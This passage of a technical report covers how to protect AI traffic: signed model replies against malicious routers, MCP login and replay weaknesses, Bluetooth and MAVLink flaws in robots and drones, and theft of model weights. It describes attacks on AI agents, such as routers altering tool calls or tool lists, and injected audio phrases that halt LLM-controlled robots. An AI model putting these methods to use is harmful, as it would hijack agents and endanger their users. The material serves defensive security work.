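5. The shim computes the same fingerprints from the request it sent and the reply it received. It passes the reply to the agent only if they match and the signature is valid.

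In symbols, the gateway signs

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩

where *s* is the session, *t* the turn, *q* the request and *c* the executable part of the reply. The function κ puts each into the standard format, and *H* is the hash. The session and turn numbers prevent a router from replaying an old signed reply. The request's fingerprint prevents a different trick, in which the router asks the model its own question and passes on the genuinely signed answer.

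Signing the exact bytes of the whole reply would be simpler, but honest routers often reorder fields, alter spacing or combine a stream into one message, and any of these changes would invalidate the signature. The reseller NanoGPT provides signed receipts, but it normally rebuilds non-streamed replies, so their bytes differ from those the receipt covers. Customers who want to check such a reply must request an "exact" mode. Sign-c avoids this problem by ignoring the prose and standardising the rest.

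A router might instead delete the signature and hope that the agent accepts the reply as coming from a provider that doesn't sign. To prevent this, the shim stores in advance a list of the providers that sign and their public keys, and it rejects any unsigned reply from them. The shim must get this list without going through the router, either from the provider's website or with its installation files. The router can then only forward the reply intact or cause a visible failure. Software that accepts unsigned replies for convenience loses this protection. For example, *llm sign*, an open-source library for checking signed replies, has an optional mode that accepts unsigned replies too.

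In Luo and colleagues' tests, sign-c rejected every altered reply and accepted all 694 unaltered ones in one benchmark. But the only harmless changes they tested were reordered fields and different spacing. They did not test routers that reassemble streams or convert replies between providers' formats, so false rejections could be more common in practice.

The signing, checking and optional encryption added 2.97 milliseconds to a median reply time of 17.8 seconds, a reported overhead of 0.0167%. For a reply that takes half a second, the same delay would add about 0.6%, still too short to notice. The figure covers computing time but not the cost of protecting signing keys across a large provider's data centres.

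### AEX and streamed replies

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signature that covers the whole reply, including the prose. Sign-c would let a router change prose that a person acts on, such as a dose or a bank account number. AEX also standardises field order, spacing and number format before signing, so changes to these don't invalidate the signature.

AEX handles streaming with a hash chain. The chain starts with a fingerprint of the request, and each piece of the reply then updates it:

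chainᵢ = *H*(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*i* ‖ pieceᵢ))

Here ‖ means joining two values end to end, and the formula leaves out some fixed labels. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so adding, removing, changing or reordering a piece changes the final value, which the provider signs. If a router cuts the stream short, the final signature is missing. The provider can also sign checkpoints so the customer can verify part of a reply before the rest arrives. Without checkpoints, a careful agent has to wait for the end of the stream before it runs any tool call.

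Some routers change messages for good reasons, such as to remove personal data or combine a stream into one reply. AEX lets a router trusted by the customer issue a signed receipt linking the original to the new version. The receipt shows which router made the change, but not that the change was reasonable, and the customer may never see the original. A trusted router that turns malicious can therefore sign a receipt for a harmful edit.

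A customer can mark the signature as "required", so that an honest service that can't provide one returns an error instead of silently leaving it out. But a malicious router could remove both the mark and the signature, so the customer's software must also reject unsigned replies, as the sign-c shim does.

Guan tested AEX on one computer with a simulated provider. Checking a reply typically took between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds, but the test shows little about how AEX would work with real models, routers and networks.

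### What a signature leaves open

A command can be harmful even if its signature is valid. If a prompt injection or a model's own mistake produces a harmful command, the provider will sign it like any other. Signatures therefore work best alongside an allowlist, which can block a dangerous command regardless of who wrote it.

Signing also leaves the prompt readable, so a router can still copy the source code and passwords in a request, even if it can't change the reply undetected. Sign-c can also encrypt the message body, leaving only details such as the model's name visible for routing, but the encryption ends at the gateway, before the message reaches the model.

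A signature also doesn't prove which model produced a reply, since a dishonest provider could sign the output of a cheaper one. Anthropic's FlashProve, a research prototype, can prove this mathematically. But Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that it needs roughly 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary use, and that a proof for a 1,024-token request is almost 19 megabytes. A signature requires far fewer resources because it relies on the provider's honesty.

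The main obstacle is that providers have to take part. In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked the company to sign its API replies. Another user objected that thousands of servers generate replies, some run by other companies, and that a key stored on all of them would not stay secret. The first user suggested a separate, better-protected signing service. That would protect the key, but an intruder on a model server could still alter a reply before it was signed.

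Providers may also see little benefit. Customers who connect directly already get TLS protection all the way to the provider's servers, and some of the routers where signatures are most needed resell access without the provider's permission. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that detecting bad routers can't solve the problem on its own, and that a workable defence must suit the incentives of users, routers and providers. It proposes introducing protections in stages, each useful by itself.

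### Who signs replies now

As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have announced signatures for their API replies. Liu and colleagues wrote in April that no provider enforced such a check.

Some smaller companies do sign their replies. Phala issues a signed receipt for each exchange, but ordinary web software doesn't check it, so the customer has to add that step. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* describes a signature on every reply from its EigenAI service. The signature covers a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output text, but the documentation doesn't list tool calls, which most need protection when the model is running an agent.

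Customers also have to check the signatures themselves. 0G's *Verifiable Execution* describes a service in which providers sign every reply and the router checks the signature if the customer asks. This is convenient, but a dishonest router could alter the reply and report that the check had succeeded.

There is no agreed standard yet. The IETF's *AIR v1* (2026), a July draft, proposes a common format for signed receipts containing fingerprints of the request and the reply. It requires the model to run in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator.

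The same kind of hardware can protect the router instead, without the model provider's cooperation. Xie and colleagues propose running the router inside it so that the operator can't read or alter the traffic. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) adds a signed record of the route, the token count and the complete reply. In tests of the software, this added less than 0.442 milliseconds to 95% of requests. Until routers or major providers adopt something like this, a developer who wants assurance that a tool call came from GPT or Claude has to connect directly to a company that runs the model.

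## Protocols between agents and their tools

A signature on the model's reply protects a tool call only until it reaches the agent. The agent then sends the call to the tool, and if the tool runs on another company's server, the call crosses a second connection with its own login. The usual standard for these calls is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. TLS keeps eavesdroppers out of the connection, but an intruder can still copy decrypted messages from a server's log, a company gateway or a compromised machine. What the intruder can do with a copied message depends largely on the protocol, in particular on whether the message contains a reusable secret and whether the server can recognise a copy or a forgery.

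### One tool call, before and after July 2026

MCP messages pass between a client, which is part of the agent's software, and a server, which offers the tools. If both run on the same machine, they can exchange messages without a network. Remote servers use HTTP. The version of MCP published on 28 July 2026 considerably changed how clients communicate with remote servers, but GitHub (2026) notes that the main libraries still work with older versions.

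In its announcement of the change, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project gives the example of a search for otters. Under the previous version, the full exchange goes as follows:

1. **Connection.** The client opens a TLS connection to the server's address and checks its certificate.
2. **Session.** The client sends an "initialize" message with its name and protocol version. The server answers and may issue a session ID, which the client must attach to every later request.
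3. **Tool list.** The client asks what tools the server has. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts, and the agent shows these to the model.
4. **Tool call.** The model decides to search, so the client sends the tool's name, `search`, and the query, "otters".
5. **Result.** The server runs the search and returns what it found, which the agent adds to the conversation.

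The July version removes the second step. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's details, so any of the operator's machines can answer it. Session IDs were already optional (Vaswani, 2026, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*).

A man-in-the-middle can influence many more actions by altering the tool list than by altering a single tool call, because the model reads the descriptions in the list to decide which tools to use and how. The July version also lets clients, and sometimes shared gateways, store the list for a period that the server sets, so an altered list could stay in use after the attacker has gone.

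Clients must now repeat the tool's name in a header, so that gateways can route a request without reading its body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to reject the request if the two names differ. This catches an edit that changes only one of the names, but anyone who can change the body can usually change the header too.

### Who is calling, and who wrote the message

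A company's agent might pay suppliers through a remote MCP server. TLS prevents outsiders from reading or changing a request in transit. Authentication identifies the customer making the request, and authorisation determines what that customer may do, such as view invoices but not pay them. Message integrity lets the server check who wrote a particular request and that nobody has changed it since.

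If a gateway decrypts the request on the way, the server can't tell from TLS whether the agent or the gateway wrote "pay £4,000".

MCP uses OAuth for authentication and authorisation. OAuth is a standard that lets a program use someone's account on another service without learning the password. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client first sends a request without an access token, and the server rejects it and identifies the login service to use. The client opens that service's login page in the user's browser. Once the user approves, the service sends a one-time code to the client's callback address. The client exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to every later request.

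MCP requires PKCE, which protects against an attacker who intercepts the authorization code. The client generates a secret at the start and sends the login service only a hash of it. To exchange the code for an access token, the client must then send the secret itself, so an attacker who has only the code can't use it.

PKCE doesn't protect the access token that the client receives at the end. This is normally a bearer token. *EPOP* (2026), a draft internet standard, explains that a bearer token works for anyone who has it, much like an API key. MCP limits where a thief can use the token. A server must reject any token issued for a different server, and must not pass a client's token on to another service. If all the servers follow these rules, a dishonest weather service can't use its customers' tokens to make payments elsewhere.

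### Resending a payment

Suppose the agent sends a request to pay a £4,000 invoice, and the payment server saves the full request, including the access token, in a log. An intruder who copies the log could resend the request so that the company pays twice, or use the token in a new request that pays their own account.

TLS would have stopped an eavesdropper from reading the request on the network, and would normally stop one from resending the encrypted data. (Early data, an optional feature of TLS 1.3, lacks this protection, so it is unsuitable for payments.) But the intruder has the readable request and can send it over a new TLS connection.

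Short-lived access tokens help against slow intruders. A token that expires after five minutes is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day, but a program watching the log can use it within seconds.

A token bound to the client's key is much harder to misuse. In DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the client signs a short proof for each request with its private key, and the server rejects the token without a valid proof. The proof covers the request's address and method, the time, a unique ID and a hash of the token, but not the request's body. This is a particular weakness for MCP, because every message to a server is a POST request to the same address. A gateway could therefore hold back a harmless tool call and use its proof for a payment. The server also has to remember which proofs it has seen, or it may accept a copied one while the timestamp is recent.

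A nonce is a value that the server accepts only once, so the server rejects a copy of a request that contains one. However, an intruder can put a fresh nonce in a new request. A signature over the whole request prevents the intruder from changing the account number or signing a new payment, but an exact copy still has a valid signature. The agent therefore needs to sign a request that contains both a nonce and an expiry time.

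| Protection | Resending the copied request | New payment with the stolen token |
|---|---|---|
| TLS | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| Short-lived token | Stops it after the token expires | Stops it after the token expires |
| Token bound to the client's key | Stops it if the server rejects used proofs | Stops it, unless the thief has an unused proof |
| Nonce alone | Stops it | Does not stop it |
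| Signed request alone | Does not stop it | Stops it |
| Signed request with a nonce and expiry time | Stops it | Stops it |

Even the last option fails if the intruder controls the agent's machine and can use its private key. A man-in-the-middle can also hold back a signed request and deliver it any time before it expires.

Some servers on the older version may be even easier to attack. If a server identifies customers by session ID alone, anyone who copies the ID can make payments as that customer. Short-lived or key-bound tokens wouldn't help, because the server doesn't check them.

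Payments can also repeat without an attacker. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes, a client that loses its connection before getting an answer has to send the request again under a new request ID. The server may already have made the payment, and the new ID makes the second request look unrelated. A server that refused to pay the same invoice number twice would prevent the second payment and also stop the intruder's exact copy.

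### The NSA's criticisms and the current specification

The US National Security Agency (NSA) raised several of these problems in May 2026 in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a guide for organisations that use the protocol. The agency argues that MCP spread faster than its security developed and leaves too much to developers. It reviewed the November 2025 version, and the July version has since addressed some of the agency's points.

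Authorisation is still optional in the July specification, which leaves the most basic weakness in place. The specification recommends authentication for remote servers but does not require it. There is a reasonable case for this, since a server that only gives public weather forecasts has little need for a login. But a developer may later connect the same server to private data and forget to add one. The NSA gives a similar example, of a weather server that someone repurposes to handle information about users at each location.

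The NSA also objected that MCP did not require developers to make access tokens expire, replace them or prevent their reuse. This is now only partly true. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) still only recommends short-lived access tokens, so a login service could issue one that lasts a year, though servers must reject tokens once they expire. A client gets new access tokens with a longer-lived secret called a refresh token. If the client can't reliably keep a secret, as with desktop apps, the login service must replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. If a thief and the real client both try to use the same refresh token, the second attempt reveals the theft.

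The NSA was also concerned about session hijacking, in which an attacker uses a stolen session to impersonate a client and send harmful prompts or commands. The July version has no sessions, but a similar attack is still possible. A server that needs to remember something between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the model an ID called a handle, which the model includes in later tool calls. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that an attacker could steal or guess a handle. Servers must not accept a handle as proof of identity, and should check that it belongs to the user whose access token came with the request.

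That check matters more for handles than it did for session IDs, because more parties can see a handle. A session ID travelled in a header between the client and the MCP server, whereas a handle is part of the model's conversation and so also reaches the model provider and any router along the way. The access token normally stays out of the conversation, so a router that steals a handle can't use it if the server ties each handle to its user.

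The NSA's criticism about replay still largely holds. The standard access token is a bearer token, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's roadmap, published after the July version, lists finalising DPoP as future work. The project also says that existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens".

The NSA recommends signing sensitive messages, because MCP relies on TLS and cannot check that a connection uses it. Each signed message should include an expiry time and information that lets the recipient detect a repeated message, as in the payment example. The July list of changes doesn't mention message signatures, so this advice still applies. But the NSA does not specify a format. A company that runs both the client and the server can choose its own, while a public server with thousands of different clients can't easily require signatures until the protocol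 defines them.

### How many servers require a login

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live MCP servers using two search engines that index internet-connected machines. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in, 29% used fixed keys and 30.45% used OAuth. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) gathered candidate servers in July from eleven sources, including software registries and MCP directories, and reported that 91.8% of the 414 servers it audited had no OAuth.

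The two headline figures measure different things. A server without OAuth may still require a key, so the 91.8% includes servers that do check who is calling. Both studies have data on both questions:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 69.5% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| No login or key at all | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 |

Padilla's higher figure for missing OAuth probably comes largely from how he chose servers. He tested only those that answered an opening message sent without a login. A server that follows MCP's OAuth rules normally rejects a request without an access token, so his method left out many servers that use OAuth.

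The same method should also have raised the share of completely open servers, yet Padilla found a smaller share than Zhou and colleagues did. His sources may include more commercial services, which tend to require a key. His count comes from a single scan on 21 July, and 41.6% of the servers it found had disappeared three days later. With so much turnover, neither percentage is a precise estimate for all MCP servers. Both studies also miss servers inside private networks.

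Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers in their study, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a company's internal customer database that exposed more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses to anyone who connected.

These figures show how often an attacker can call the tools directly, without intercepting anything. They don't show that the traffic was unencrypted. A server can use TLS correctly and still let anyone who connects run its tools, and a server that requires a key can expose it by accepting plain HTTP. Zhou and colleagues assumed that TLS was working, and Padilla excluded attackers who intercept other people's connections. Neither reports how many servers lacked encryption.

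### Login flaws that encryption doesn't prevent

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The sample wasn't random, because they needed servers that let new clients register automatically and could test only 119 of the 1,118 that advertised this. The most common flaw, found in 114 of the 119, was in automatic registration itself. Servers that approve each client by hand might do much better, so the result doesn't show that every OAuth server is flawed.

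The common flaw is that anyone can register a client with any callback address. An attacker registers a client with their own address and sends the victim a link to the real login page. If the victim approves the request, the login service sends the code straight to the attacker, who exchanges it for an access token. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the login and knows the secret that PKCE checks. Every connection in this attack can be encrypted and have valid certificates.

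The victim might notice the strange callback address if the login page displayed it, but 72 of the 119 servers didn't. Eighty-one accepted logins without PKCE or with a weak form of it that sends the secret itself instead of a hash. Six allowed replay by accepting a one-time code a second time.

The July specification discourages automatic registration in favor of having each client identify itself with a web address where it publishes its details, including its permitted callback addresses. Login pages that support this method must show the user where the code will go. Servers that haven't updated remain exposed, and a user can still approve a malicious request without reading the page.

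### Signed manifests

Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, propose signing every tool request, much as the NSA recommends. Their software first turns the request into a "manifest", a record with three parts:

*M* = (*M*ᵤ, *M*ₘ, τ)

Here *M*ᵤ is what the user asked for, *M*ₘ is the tool and permissions the request needs, and τ is a timestamp. The software puts the manifest into a standard format and checks it against a list of rules, such as which tools the agent may use. If the manifest passes, the software signs a hash of it. A second check verifies the signature before the tool runs, and the system then adds the manifest to an append-only log. If any check fails, the tool doesn't run.

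In the payment example, an attacker who changed the account number would invalidate the signature. The protection against resending is weaker than it looks. Jamshidi and colleagues give an upper limit for the chance of a successful replay:

*P*(replay) ≤ ε / *T*

*T* is how long a manifest stays valid, and ε allows for inaccurate clocks and network delays. If ε is one second and manifests last one minute, the limit is 1.7%. If they last ten minutes, it falls to 0.17%, even though an attacker has ten times as long to resend a copy. The formula makes sense only for copies that arrive after the manifest expires. A copy that arrives earlier has a valid timestamp and signature, so the server must also remember the ID of each request it has accepted.

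In tests with up to 50,000 manifests, the system rejected more than 98.7% of those that were expired, malformed, replayed or against the rules. Verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices, which is negligible for most tools. The rejection rate is less reassuring, because a computer should be able to spot an expired timestamp or a repeated ID every time. At 98.7%, 13 of every 1,000 bad payment requests would get through.

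Signing at this stage also can't undo an earlier change. If a router has altered the model's reply, the agent's software will sign a manifest built from the altered tool call, unless a provider's signature on the reply exposes the change first.

### Messages between agents

Agents also give tasks to other agents, and Google introduced the A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol for this in 2025. An A2A agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills and how to log in, and it can sign the card so that others can detect changes. The signature protects only the card, so agents still need to protect the tasks they send each other against theft and replay. The MCP project is working on similar cards for servers.

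It isn't known whether A2A services have the same login flaws as MCP servers. Zhou and colleagues expect MCP's practices to influence A2A but did not test this. Delegation also makes authorisation harder. If one agent asks another to pay an invoice, the payment server receives the request from the second agent and needs evidence that the first was allowed to ask for it. If the first agent hands over its access token, the second can use it for anything the token permits, not just to pay that invoice. The MCP project's roadmap includes a standard way for an agent to pass on narrower permissions than its own.

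## Commands to robots and drones

A forged command can make a robot hit a person, and that harm can't be undone, whereas a company can often recover the money from a forged payment. A 50 kg robot moving at 3 metres per second has 225 joules of kinetic energy (Sabouri, 2026, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*), about as much as a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres. Many robots and drones receive their commands by radio, so anyone close enough can pick up the signals and send their own. To attack a wired connection, they would need access to a cable or a machine on the route.

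Delaying a command can be as harmful as altering it. Sabouri writes that a delay of 50 milliseconds, which would barely affect a wheeled robot, can make a four-legged robot miss a step on stairs and fall. This can't be true of every command, because Sabouri also describes delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds as acceptable for steering with a handheld controller in the same survey. It is plausible when the robot needs the delayed data to keep its balance. Encryption doesn't prevent this kind of attack, since an attacker can jam a radio link without reading or forging messages.

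### Unitree's Bluetooth set-up channel

Unitree, whose phone app accepted any certificate, makes relatively affordable four-legged and humanoid robots, so security researchers have studied them closely. To connect a robot to Wi-Fi, the owner sends it the network's name and password over Bluetooth. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in this channel that let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of the robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the affected models as the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1.

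The attack combined three flaws. The robots all encrypted their Bluetooth messages with the same built-in keys, so the keys from one robot worked on every other, like the key in DeepSeek's app. They accepted anyone who could encrypt a fixed word with those keys as an authorised user. They also passed Wi-Fi settings to the operating system without checking them, so an attacker could hide a command in a settings field and the robot would run it with full administrator rights.

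Makris and Finisterre published a demonstration that only reboots the robot. They warned that an attacker could also install spying software or make an infected robot attack other robots nearby. Makris was particularly concerned that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2.

The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice from AHA!, a security group that published one of the flaws, the company said in July that a fix might take years. On 29 September, after the flaws became public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! reported on 7 October that recent updates had not fixed the flaw it had published.

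In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed another way to take over a G1 by Bluetooth. Paganini (2026) explains in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of its key, which only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. But the service decrypted it for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. Further flaws in the robot's Bluetooth software then let an attacker take full control. Laflamme warned that the attacker could switch off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg).

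Unitree responded much better this time. By 6 August it had added the ownership check and paid Laflamme $5,000 for this report and another. Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal. The flaws in the robot's own software are harder to fix. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) found no firmware version confirmed to fix them, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an official vulnerability record, lists versions up to 1.5.2 as affected. Laflamme tested the attack on only two robots in one room, so it isn't clear how well it would spread through a warehouse full of robots.

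Unitree's software updates had a similar weakness. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says the company protected updates with encryption that an attacker could undo, so a robot might trust an altered update. The flaw appeared to affect all Unitree products as of 26 February 2026. A digital signature would protect updates better because the robots would hold only the public key.

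### The G1's encryption and telemetry

The security company Alias Robotics studied the G1 more broadly. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes taking one apart, analysing its software and monitoring its network traffic. The robot encrypts its configuration files in two layers. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that they fully broke the outer layer, which used the same key on several G1 units, and partly broke the inner one. They still call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison table lists the robot as having no built-in secrets, which contradicts their findings.

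The G1 also sends a status report to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its owner. In a ten-minute recording, each report was about 4.5 kilobytes long and covered the battery, the joints, the robot's orientation and the programs it was running. The robot sends these reports over TLS, so its owner can't easily read them, and the researchers had to capture the data inside the robot before it was encrypted.

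It is less clear whether the G1 sends sound and video to these servers. The abstract of the full study says that it does, but the shorter paper says that the researchers' "limited telemetry inspection" could not confirm this. Their traffic figures are also inconclusive. They measured about a million bits per second going to the main server, but a 4.6-kilobyte report every 300 seconds averages only about 120 bits per second. They don't explain the difference. The higher figure may be a brief peak, or the robot may have been sending other data that they did not decode.

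The evidence of a leak on the local network is stronger. The G1's components exchange sound, video and laser scans without encryption, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say someone on the same part of the network can collect this data just by listening.

None of this shows that criminals have used the flaws. Mayoral-Vilches quotes a review that found no major, publicly documented attack on a humanoid robot as of 2025.

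### Optional security in ROS 2 and MAVLink

Many robots run on ROS 2, a free software framework in which separate programs, such as one for the camera and one for the motors, send each other messages. ROS 2 can give each program a certificate, encrypt the messages and limit what each program may send, but these features are off by default, according to its documentation. Even after a developer turns them on, a program with faulty security files starts without protection unless the developer has chosen a strict setting, so one mistake can leave part of a robot unprotected while everything seems to work. *RIPA* (2026), a study of attacks on ROS 2 robots controlled by language models, says that running without this security "remains the common configuration in practice".

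Many drones use MAVLink, a protocol for messages between a drone and its ground station. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) explains that version 1 has no authentication, so anyone transmitting on the right frequency can send commands. Version 2 offers optional signing but no encryption. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* specifies that the sender adds 13 bytes to each message: one to identify the link, six for a timestamp and six for the signature, where

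signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key ‖ message ‖ link ‖ timestamp)

A MAVLink signature is 48 bits long and is computed with SHA-256, a standard hash function. Unlike a digital signature, it depends on a secret key that both sides share, so anyone who can check a signature can also forge one. Forty-eight bits is short, but an attacker without the key has to try each guess on the drone. At 10,000 guesses per second, trying every value would take nearly 900 years. A weak key is a bigger risk, because MAVLink allows users to generate the key from a typed phrase, and an attacker who has recorded a signed message can test likely phrases against it on their own computer.

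PX4, one of the two main open-source autopilots that use MAVLink, has message signing off by default. NVD's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) warns that when signing is off, anyone with access to the link can send any message, including one that opens a command line on the drone. The US government's ICS-CERT team rated the vulnerability 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Owners who want signing must also install a key, because without one the autopilot accepts every message regardless of the signing setting, according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*.

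### Replaying a "land" command

Suppose an attacker records a pilot's "land" command and sends it again the next day, when the drone is over a lake.

| Protection | What it prevents | What the drone does with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption alone | Reading the command | Lands, if the key is the same. The attacker saw the drone land the first time, so doesn't need to read the message |
| Signature alone | Changing the command or inventing a new one | Lands, because an exact copy has a valid signature |
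| Timestamp alone | Resending the command unedited | Lands, if the attacker replaces the old time with the current one |
| Signature that covers a timestamp | Changing, inventing or later resending a command | Rejects it as out of date |

MAVLink's signing uses the last method. A drone rejects a signed message if its timestamp is earlier than that of the previous message from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the drone's own clock. But as with a signed payment request, an attacker can still hold back a new command, here for up to a minute, during which a drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 900 metres.

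A shorter limit reduces this risk. Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025), in *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, built a system for military drones and ground vehicles that rejects messages outside a 0.4-second window, in which the same drone would travel only 6 metres. This requires accurate clocks and a fast link. Messages took about 0.4 seconds to arrive on the slow military radios they also tested, so the window would leave almost no margin.

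After a restart, PX4 may also accept commands recorded on an earlier flight, until it learns the correct time or receives a newer message from the real ground station. It saves the latest timestamp when it shuts down properly, but most people turn a drone off by pulling out the battery, so the saved time usually dates from when the owner installed the key. A replayed command to start the motors could injure someone standing next to the drone.

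PX4 also accepts a few kinds of unsigned message even in its strictest mode, including collision warnings and reports of nearby aircraft, because some equipment that sends them can't sign them. An attacker without the key could therefore report an aircraft that isn't there.

### What protection costs

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists several reasons engineers leave these protections off: slower control, higher power use, heavier hardware and poor compatibility with existing systems.

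How much signing slows MAVLink messages depends mainly on the radio. Drone telemetry radios typically carry 19.2 to 250 kilobits per second, so the 13 bytes that signing adds to each message take 5.4 milliseconds to send on the slowest and 0.4 milliseconds on the fastest. At 50 messages per second, signatures would use 27% of the slowest link's capacity and 2% of the fastest link's.

Processing seems to add little delay. Rebolo and colleagues reviewed earlier tests, including some on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, and concluded that modern encryption is practical on commercial drones. In their own tests, each authenticated message took 1.0 to 2.7 milliseconds to process, though on laptops and a tablet, which are much faster than most flight controllers. By their figures, processing makes up about 0.6% of the total delay on the slow radios, although they say it is less than 0.1%.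 On Wi-Fi, where a message takes only 3 to 5 milliseconds to arrive, processing is a large share of the delay, but a few milliseconds are still far less than the 50 that Sabouri considers dangerous on stairs.

In wired tests, *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) found that ROS 2's security almost doubled the delay in some cases. The delay from encryption grew with message size, so it matters more for camera images than for short commands. Newer hardware and software may reduce the delay.

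Battery life is a weak objection to encrypting a flying drone's commands, because its motors use far more power than its processor. *MAVSec* (2019) found that adding the ChaCha20 cipher to MAVLink hardly changed processor use, although it tested a simulated drone and so did not measure battery life. Protection can also be added without changing the autopilot or ground-station software. Rebolo and colleagues did this with a small program at each end that wraps MAVLink messages in a protected format.

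Lost keys are a more serious objection. A drone with a corrupted key may reject its own pilot's commands, and PX4 accepts a new key only over a USB cable, so the key can't be replaced in flight. As a compromise, MAVLink suggests that the ground station could help find a lost drone by displaying positions from wrongly signed messages, marked as untrusted. This is sensible because a false position wastes time, while obeying a false command could cause a crash.

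An attacker may also obtain a key. PX4 stores its key on a memory card, so someone who finds a crashed drone can read the key and forge commands to any other drone that uses the same one. Giving each drone its own key prevents this. Rebolo and colleagues' system can also revoke a captured machine's certificate, but the other machines have to receive the notice, which an attacker may be able to jam.

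### Robots controlled by language models

If a robot uses a language model in the cloud, the connection between them also needs protection. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes an attack in which a man-in-the-middle replaces the model's command with "continue_cleaning()" before it reaches the motors. A filter that blocks dangerous commands would probably miss this, because cleaning is normal for the robot and is harmful only if the model had a good reason to choose something else, such as a person in the way. A provider's signature on the tool call would let the robot detect the substitution.

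In *SoK*, a review of 96 papers, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that an attacker who compromises a cloud service could also give the model false information and so influence the robot's actions. Signing commands wouldn't prevent this, because the harmful command would come from the model itself.

An attacker who can't read or change the traffic may still be able to stop the robot. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) notes that flooding the connection to the cloud would halt any planning that depends on the model. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't involve the network. The attacker injects a short phrase such as "stop immediately" into the robot's audio, and the model halts the robot because it was trained to take safety warnings seriously. Filtering out such phrases would prevent the attack, but the robot would then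 also ignore a worker shouting a real warning.

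## Model weights in transit and inside the data centre

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the provider's safeguards or monitoring, whereas intercepting a conversation exposes only one customer's data. A report on protecting weights by the research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its structure, which the weights may reveal.

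The first premise of the argument from encryption also covers the links behind the provider's public endpoint, which carry the model weights. Much of the software that AI companies use on these links sends messages unencrypted by default.

### When weights travel, and for how long

During training, a cluster regularly saves the model's weights to storage so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. When training ends, the company copies the weights to its inference servers, often in several data centres. Each server then moves them from its main processor to its GPUs over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and add-on hardware.

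GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, a fast connection made by NVIDIA. Some training methods send weights over it constantly, because no single GPU holds all of them. When customers use a finished model, the weights normally stay in the GPUs' memory, and NVLink mostly carries intermediate results. Weights also leave the data centre when companies send small models to customers' phones.

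A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the link gives the shortest possible transfer time:

| Speed of the link | Time to move 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s, a typical home connection | 22 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |
| 400 Gbit/s, a fast data-centre network | 20 seconds |

To send the weights out of the data centre, an intruder has to make an unauthorised transfer of a terabyte, which the company can notice or block. RAND's stricter measures include hardware that limits how fast data can leave. A limit of 1 Mbit/s would still allow about 25,000 tokens of text per second, at five bytes each, but sending out 1 TB would take 93 days.

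A limit like this doesn't stop someone who taps a cable, because a tap adds no traffic. But the tap has to be in place when the company moves the weights and record at the full speed of the link. It may also capture only part of the model. If a company spreads a model evenly over eight GPUs, a tap on one GPU's PCIe connection gets about an eighth of the weights.

### Why the links inside a cluster are often open

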